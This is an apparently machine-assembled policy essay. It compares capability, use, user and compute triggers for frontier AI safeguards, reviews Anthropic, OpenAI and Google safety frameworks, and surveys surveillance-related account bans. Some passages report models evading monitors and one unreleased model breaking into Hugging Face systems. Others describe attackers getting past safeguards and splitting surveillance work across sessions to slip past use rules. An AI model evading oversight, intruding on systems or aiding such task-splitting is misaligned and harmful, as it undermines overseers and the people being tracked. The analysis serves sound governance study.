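# Capability triggers and use triggers in the governance of frontier AI models

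## Four ways to decide when a safeguard applies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers and governments attach safeguards to such models, and every safeguard needs a rule for when it applies. The best-known rules depend on the model, either on how much computation went into it or on whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Other rules depend on what someone is doing with a model, or on who is using it. The choice matters because some serious harms, such as surveillance, don't require a model with unusual abilities.

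### Who builds a model, who deploys it and who uses it

A "general-purpose" model can do many kinds of work, from summarising a report to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why few firms try. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States.

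The cutoff for frontier models is a convention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a similar cutoff, at a year behind the best, and includes the systems that companies build around models. Under either definition, a model stops being frontier as it ages, even if its abilities haven't changed.

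The developer trains the model, a deployer puts it into use, and a user gives it requests. One organisation can fill all three roles, but often more are involved. For example, a contractor might build a search tool on a developer's model, which a police force installs and a detective uses. The developer knows the most about the model but may know nothing about the detective's case. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the developer is a "provider", the contractor a "downstream provider", and the police force, which uses the system under its own authority, the "deployer" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

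### What a safeguard is

Some safeguards shape how the model behaves. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block what they identify as harmful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that monitor in real time for a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

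Account checks apply safeguards based on the customer. A developer can ask who is opening an account, limit a model to customers it trusts, or close an account after misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which treats "trust-based access" as a safeguard alongside refusals. Anthropic has used a check of this kind to exempt some users from its classifiers' restrictions.

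The last kind protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's protections. Anthropic's measures for Claude Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are large, this limit slows a theft and gives the company time to notice it.

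Developers layer these measures because each one sometimes fails. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge, are even harder to protect. The developer cannot recall them, users can remove the refusal training more easily, and there is no user account to check.

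### The four triggers

A trigger is the condition that switches a safeguard or a legal duty on.

- A capability trigger applies once a model is able to do a given thing, whether or not anyone uses it that way.
- A use trigger applies because of the purpose or setting in which someone uses a model.
- A user trigger applies because of who the user, customer or owner is.
- A compute trigger applies once a developer has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation.

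*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, offers practical questions for judging any such threshold, including when the relevant fact can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. The answers differ a good deal from one type of threshold to another.

| Trigger | What someone must know | When the answer exists | Who is in a position to know |
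|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do when testers push it | During and after training, usually before release | The developer; outside testers with access |
| Use | What the model is doing, and for what purpose | Stated purpose before release; real purpose only afterwards | The user and deployer; the developer only if it can see the traffic |
| User | Who the customer is, and on whose behalf it acts | Usually after release, but before that customer's first request | Whoever sells or grants access |
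| Compute | How many operations went into training | As an estimate before training; as a total afterwards | The developer; the supplier of the computing power |

The companies' own policies rely mostly on capability triggers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of twelve policies include capability thresholds. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few policies add persuasion or manipulation. METR's table of the dangers covered does not list surveillance.

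A capability trigger is attractive because a company can test a model on its own, before anyone outside has used it. But test results predict real-world risk imperfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law imposes duties on developers who find dangerous capabilities, it gives them a reason not to look.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why compute became a stand-in for capability. More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. The figure is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it.

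Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer tests. Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of that type gain much of their capability from computation done while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

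Use triggers depend on how a model is used, which the developer knows less about. The EU AI Act relies heavily on "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That suits a product with one job, such as software for sorting job applications. But a general-purpose model has no single job, and the user decides the purpose that matters later. If the law lets the user's organisation decide whether the rule covers it, many organisations will decide that it does not. The California report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a case where this can defeat the rule. Use triggers also come too late for some dangers. A model that has learned in training to deceive people is a problem before anyone has chosen a use for it, and its users are badly placed to detect the fault.

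Identity is easier to establish than purpose, and a seller can ask for it before the first request. Yet *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the main capability and compute rules set out what developers must do but barely address who may obtain the capability. The weakness of a user trigger is that identity only roughly predicts conduct, since the same ministry may use a model both to translate letters and to watch its critics.

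### One request under all four triggers

Suppose a government agency buys 50 million phone-location records from a data broker, a firm that collects and resells personal data. Each record holds a device number, a time and a position, but no name. The agency asks a model to link the records to names and infer who attended political meetings.

The purchase is small for this trade. In 2019, journalists reported on a single broker's file with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones. At the same number of points per phone, 50 million records would cover about 12,000 phones.

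Each step is ordinary data work. Someone sorts the records by device and time, works out which address a phone returns to at night, looks up who lives there, and compares the other records with a list of meeting places and dates. Transport planners and marketing departments would recognise most of these steps. The method predates language models. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm used two weeks of location data and a free telephone directory to identify about 5 per cent of 172 drivers by name. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found that "anonymised" trails in a dataset of 100,000 real users in Japan can still be traced to individuals.

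Language models change how much human labour re-identification takes. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated location trails built around the real home and work addresses of 43 consenting volunteers in Switzerland. They searched manually and found that 25 of the 43 were identifiable from public sources. The model correctly named 18 of those 25 and misnamed one other trail. An attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average, with no human involved.

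At that price, processing the agency's 12,000 phones would cost about $27,000. The Swiss sample is too small to show that its rates would hold here, but if they did, the agency would get about 5,000 correct names and nearly 300 wrong ones.

A compute trigger may well have applied to the agency's model when the developer trained it. The developer would then have had to carry out whatever tests or reporting the law requires, regardless of who its customers were. The trigger adds no requirements when the agency loads its records. The agency might also avoid large models altogether, since Thees and colleagues think mid-sized open-weight models could plausibly handle the more structured parts of the work on ordinary hardware.

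The capability trigger does not apply. Sorting, looking up and comparing are not on any list of dangerous abilities, and a team of analysts could have given the agency the same results with more time. Safeguards already triggered by a weapons threshold do not help either. Anthropic states that its stricter measures for Claude Opus 4 "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A developer could still adopt a rule about use by training its models to refuse to unmask people, and Thees and colleagues caution that their results depend on the safety filters of the versions they used.

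A use trigger, such as a ban on tracking people's political activity, would cover the request as the agency first worded it. The ban would be hard to enforce, because an analyst can split the work into separate sessions. One could match positions to addresses, another could match addresses to names, and a third could filter a table by date and place. Only the third involves politics, and even that one looks routine if the analyst enters the meeting hall as a pair of coordinates. The developer has some chance of connecting the sessions if the model runs on the developer's servers. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no record to examine.

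A user trigger could apply earliest, when the agency asks for an account or signs a contract, before it has loaded any records. The developer might refuse police and intelligence customers, or supply them only on special terms. This would also restrict the agency's harmless work, and it would not cover a private contractor that ran the analysis and sold the agency a finished list.

Some older law works the same way without mentioning AI. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held in June 2026 that police carry out a search when they demand a person's phone-location history from a technology company (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Such a search normally requires a warrant. The rule depends on who is acting and how they get the data, regardless of the software they use afterwards. It may not cover the invented agency, which bought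 its records. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, American agencies maintain that the warrant requirement covers compelled disclosure but not commercial purchases.

### Harm without a dangerous output

A single answer containing working instructions for a lethal pathogen is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so evaluators can learn something about the risk by testing the model alone. In the location case, a single answer might contain only what a neighbour could know, such as that the tenant of a certain flat probably went to a meeting on a Tuesday evening.

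Part of the harm comes from scale. Just Security recounts that during the Vietnam War a US Army programme used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The effort this took limited how much surveillance was possible. In a letter on domestic surveillance, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) lists scarce resources and legal checks among the reasons federal agencies have largely been unable to review personal data in such quantities. Cheap analysis removes the resource limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the result as turning "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

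Purpose matters too, and it cannot be determined from the output. Health officials tracing an outbreak among people at a meeting would want the same list of attendees as an official looking for opponents of the government.

The authority of whoever holds the list also matters. A marketing firm can send advertisements to the people on it, while a state can put them on a watchlist, refuse them an immigration benefit or send an officer to their door, including those the model wrongly identified.

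A capability threshold for surveillance, such as a set success rate at linking records to people, would work badly as a trigger. Models already on sale would cross it, and so would their successors, because hospitals and census offices need the same skill to merge their files. The developer could not withhold the skill from everyone, so it would have to ask who wanted it and why, which would amount to a user trigger or a use trigger. The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release, and that this can change its effect on society. Measuring the skill would still have some value, since a falling cost per name would show how quickly labour was ceasing to limit surveillance.

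## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build theirs in much the same way. Each company identifies a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the capability a model would need for each. It then tests new models for these capabilities and sets out safeguards for any model that has one.

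Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and appears to still be in force, although OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now needed a broader approach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

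### The thresholds

At OpenAI, a model with "High" capability generally needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google separates "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm, from lower "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic describes each threshold in words.

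| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; or stands in for scarce experts in making new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or makes a threat without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm; a lower level covers significant harm |
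| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: improves itself without people | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially; or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
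| Models acting against their developers' intentions | People rely on the system heavily, and it has sensitive access and some capacity for subterfuge | Under research, no threshold | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough to threaten human control (lower level) |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm (exploratory) |

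None of the three companies has a threshold for surveillance or for intelligence analysis.

The definitions describe imagined attackers in detail. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns help for someone with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its higher threshold concerns help for a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and it covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools of 2021. These descriptions are used to set how hard the tests should be, and the threshold applies to the model even if no such person ever uses it.

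Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the company's risk assessments. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

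### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows the lower weapons threshold being applied. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found.

Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 for short. When it released an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, requires a model that can replace rare expert talent. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

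The judgement about Mythos 5.1 therefore also matters for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic made it with "some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic's judgement depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. Mythos 5.1 had failed to give the testers strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such findings depend on the testers' skill, so they are harder for an outsider to repeat than an automated score.

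For a model at CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep up what it calls its ASL-3 protections (the letters stand for AI Safety Level). They include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls on the weights. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, describes how it planned in 2024 to arrange the safeguards on use in four layers:

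1. Access controls set how strict the other safeguards are for a given customer.
2. Classifiers work in real time and update their score as the model writes, without waiting for the full answer.
3. A slower check looks for anything the classifiers missed. A cheap model skims the conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
4. Staff look for new jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get past the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to recognise them.

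Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards hinder biologists as well as terrorists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent because too many were false alarms. The company still bars work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or an attack.

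The same system card reports how Opus 5.5 behaved in conversations of several turns. It did better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion or behaviour. Anthropic also tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated influence operation, and found it more capable than Opus 5. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* attaches safeguards only to the biology results. It has no threshold for a model's ability to run a covert campaign or its willingness to help track someone.

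### OpenAI's five criteria, applied to three other harms

OpenAI publishes the criteria by which it decides what to track. A capability must create a risk that meets all five:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
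- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, with those actors or for that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm follows at once, or becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three harms for which OpenAI has no threshold can serve as test cases. In the first, a government uses a model to link a whole population's movements, purchases and messages and to list the government's critics. In the second, an intelligence agency's model misreads intercepted messages and reports that a building full of civilians is a weapons store. In the third, a political party's contractor uses a model to run thousands of false personas before an election. The verdicts here are the author's, not OpenAI's, and the author counts a harm as "plausible" whenever a model could help cause it.

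| Criterion | Mass surveillance | Wrong intelligence assessment | Covert election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Doubtful | No | In part |
| Severe | No | Only if it sets off something larger | No |
| Net new | Probably, on cost | No | Probably, on cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Mass surveillance fails OpenAI's criteria mainly on severity. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, which leaves out the harm to someone who stops going to meetings for fear of a watchlist. If the government later killed people on the list, OpenAI would have to trace those deaths to the model's ability to link records, when the more obvious cause is the government's decision. Surveillance also does its harm gradually, and a court or a new government can end the programme and have the files destroyed. Surveillance has a stronger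 case on novelty, even though states have long watched their critics, because OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that are new "for that cost", and Thees and colleagues found that a model can now unmask people very cheaply.

The wrong intelligence assessment does not meet the novelty criterion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts wrongly concluded, without language models, that the country had chemical and biological weapons. The harm is also hard to measure, because a tester can count a model's errors but the damage depends on how much officials trust its answers and who checks them. A capability threshold might apply to the wrong model, since a more capable model presumably makes fewer mistakes, although people may also check it less often. A single mistaken strike could kill dozens or hundreds of people and still fall below OpenAI's severity threshold of "thousands".

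The election campaign also does not meet the severity criterion, because it can change who governs a country without injuring anyone. Anthropic's simulated operation shows that a developer can measure part of the relevant skill, but not how many votes a real campaign would change. A court may be able to annul the result, but only if someone uncovers the campaign in time. OpenAI similarly concluded that persuasion in general did not fit the criteria, and dropped it from its tracked categories in 2025.

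OpenAI could add a measure of lost rights or liberties to its definition of severe harm. Surveillance and election campaigns might then meet the severity requirement, but surveillance would still have difficulty meeting the requirement for a test that closely tracks the harm, because hospitals need the same record-linking skill.

### Threat actors and paying customers

Google defines misuse as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models to cause harm". Its glossary does not define "threat actor", but the threat actors Google describes are hostile outsiders, such as well-resourced groups that might try to steal the weights. Google also mentions states as parties that might be interested in a model good at cyberattacks.

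A police force that pays for its account and breaks no law does not fit that description, and Google's procedure does little to identify such a customer. If a model is below every threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, regardless of who the customers are. It reasons that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to Google's risk scenarios.

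When a model is above a misuse threshold, Google considers how it will release the model, and notes that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large, public ones. This makes sense for weapons, because fewer users means fewer potential attackers. But for surveillance, a private contract with one interior ministry may do more harm than a public release to millions of people who have no population to monitor.

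OpenAI's safeguards similarly address two sources of danger, a "malicious user" and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic considers a wider range of threats at its threshold for automated research, where it recommends that developers guard against users backed by leading states and against their own staff, including the chief executive. Even at that threshold, the recommendation covers only catastrophic harm.

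### Where use already counts

Anthropic's thresholds depend on use as well as capability. The first column of its table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the row on AI in high-stakes settings combines the two. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Only the last of these is a property of the model, so an organisation could push a system over the threshold by giving it more access and responsibility, without changing the model.

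Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, and says it may later apply to systems in government. The threshold covers sabotage by the model, so a model that compiles a ministry's list of dissidents as instructed does not meet it, even if the ministry relies heavily on the model.

One of Google's thresholds for AI research applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, substantially speeding up progress compared with the past. Two equally capable models could fall on different sides of this threshold if Google had used only one of them this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar tests. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic asks whether it observes or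 expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

For these research thresholds, the company monitors its own use of its model. Google says that it may use information about its own progress, in addition to tests, to judge whether it is near a threshold. It has no comparable information about what customers do with the model, which may be one reason why use counts toward these thresholds and not others.

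Companies also consider users and their purposes when they relax a safeguard. Under its 2024 plan, Anthropic would judge applicants for looser restrictions by their general trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. These are effectively user and use triggers, although they apply only after a capability trigger has brought in the safeguard. They show that a developer can ask customers who they are and what they want the model for, at least when there are few enough customers to vet and they have a reason to cooperate.

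### The case for capability triggers

OpenAI's development of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 showed the advantage of testing before release. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent.

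OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a further exercise based on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. During the exercise, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first.

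No rule about customers' uses could have prompted those steps, because Astra had no customers yet. But OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. Testing before release can also be dangerous. While OpenAI was evaluating another unreleased model, that model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

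With a capability trigger, the company also doesn't have to work out which customers are lying. OpenAI tests models with refusals largely switched off and the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of them. If the tests show enough danger, safeguards apply to everyone by default, and customers have to qualify for exceptions. This is a sensible default for something like a lethal pathogen, since trusting one wrong person could be enough to cause a disaster.

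The risk of theft is another reason to base thresholds on capability rather than use. A thief who strips the safeguards from stolen weights has not agreed to any terms of use, and the company cannot recall the copy. Security measures therefore have to be in place by the time the model becomes dangerous, however its legitimate customers use it.

Finally, a short list keeps attention on the worst outcomes. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other legal obligations in separate documents. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker object that this focus draws attention away from existing military uses.

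These arguments are most convincing for abilities that few models have and that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as helping with a novel pathogen. They are less convincing for abilities like matching addresses to names.

### How firmly the triggers bind

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened this promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

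Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The weakness of this reasoning is that no developer would stop if all of them followed it. Anthropic does still promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

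The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed controls for future levels of capability. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, which it publishes in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic can adapt an argument to unforeseen circumstances more easily than a list, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

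The other two frameworks also take competitors' models into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google considers whether similar models with weaker protections are already available, because its own release would then add less danger.

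Some thresholds have proved hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It has since revised the definition twice. Under the definition in force since July, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stays level.

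*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, said which capabilities would make it pause development, or searched systematically for risks it had not yet thought of. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse. The scores also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks.

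### What the companies leave to their usage policies

All three companies say other policies deal with the harms their frameworks omit. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and points to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google presents its framework as a complement to its wider responsibility and safety practices.

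This division is reasonable because a policy written to prevent pandemics does not have to govern everything else a customer might do. But the two kinds of policy take effect at different times. OpenAI and Google commit not to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold until they judge the remaining risk low enough. A usage policy usually takes effect after the customer has the model, and the company can enforce it only if it notices a breach.

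Anthropic also has measures to support compliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It publishes the Risk Reports, commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, and lets staff report breaches anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A contract to analyse a population's phone records could pass this review, because it crosses none of the thresholds.

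## Accounts banned for surveillance work: acceptable-use policies in practice

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a developer's contract that lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both forbid surveillance, although neither company has a capability threshold for it. Since early 2025, both companies have described some of the customers they banned for breaking this rule. These cases show how well a use trigger works when the company selling the model has to apply it.

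### What the rules forbid

Anthropic bans "non-consensual surveillance and profiling" and any use of its services to violate civil liberties or human rights, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The ban extends to scoring activists, journalists and political dissidents or building dossiers on them. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it prohibits "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Its rule applies to governments as well as private users, and specifically mentions regimes that seek to suppress personal freedoms.

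Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whose permission counts. Police who track a suspect's car under a warrant have a court's authority but not the suspect's consent. Read literally, Anthropic's wording forbids them to use Claude for this, while OpenAI's might allow them to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's phrase also leaves open who can give the authorisation. If a national law is enough, a government can authorise its own surveillance. In practice, the literal wording may not apply, because developers can agree different terms with government customers.

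Both rules depend on purpose, so the developer has to find out what a customer's software is for.

### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators asked for sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, picked out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One account used ChatGPT to debug code for what seemed to be the same tool.

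OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the group. It lists some of the signs that pointed to China: the users wrote in Chinese, worked during Chinese business hours, and seemed to type their requests by hand. Those signs would also fit many innocent users. The purpose was clear from the pitches, which included a description of who the tool was for.

The ban took away the operators' help with editing, translation and programming, but it probably had little effect on the tool. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for the analysis, and ran it through Ollama, a program for using such models on one's own computer. OpenAI found no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether anyone had used it.

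The requests in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) were also mostly for paperwork. Two users wanted documents for monitoring systems but did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. One asked for project plans and promotional material for a social-media "probe" that would scan for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-west China.) The system would compare transport bookings with police records and raise an alert when someone on a list of "high-risk" people travelled.

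Two other users did ask ChatGPT to investigate people. One wanted to know who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and the other who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI banned all these users. It thought they were individuals trying out ChatGPT and saw no sign that an institution had adopted it. A banned official can still write a proposal without ChatGPT, and the travel-warning system depended on bookings and police records, which OpenAI did not control.

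OpenAI's later cases have the same limitation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described monitoring and profiling with open-weight models on local machines. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm this.

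OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a request for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. Stopping there was reasonable because advice on storage is easy to find elsewhere, but the exchange also shows how much of a surveillance system is ordinary office computing.

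### When the model does the work

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. The users in these operations got much more help from the model.

In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks and compiling dossiers on targets. Claude wrote the software but did not analyse the dossiers. A ban therefore has limited effect, because the finished software keeps running after its author loses access to Claude.

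Other users had Claude do the analysis. An Iranian unit used it to go through hundreds of thousands of social-media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A user in China, probably a contractor for state security, gave Claude messages taken from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had it profile Uyghurs in Syria. The profiles noted who might be open to becoming an informant because they were short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages to possible recruits in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

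Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each dossier had to list the target's scandals and anything else that could serve as leverage. Anthropic writes that this work once took many teams of analysts, and that a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

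These cases show that when safeguards fail, current models mainly contribute labour to surveillance, as in the earlier example of the phone-location records. They are not good evidence that surveillance by chatbot grew from paperwork to full operations in a year, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and the two companies are hard to compare, with different customers and different ways of investigating.

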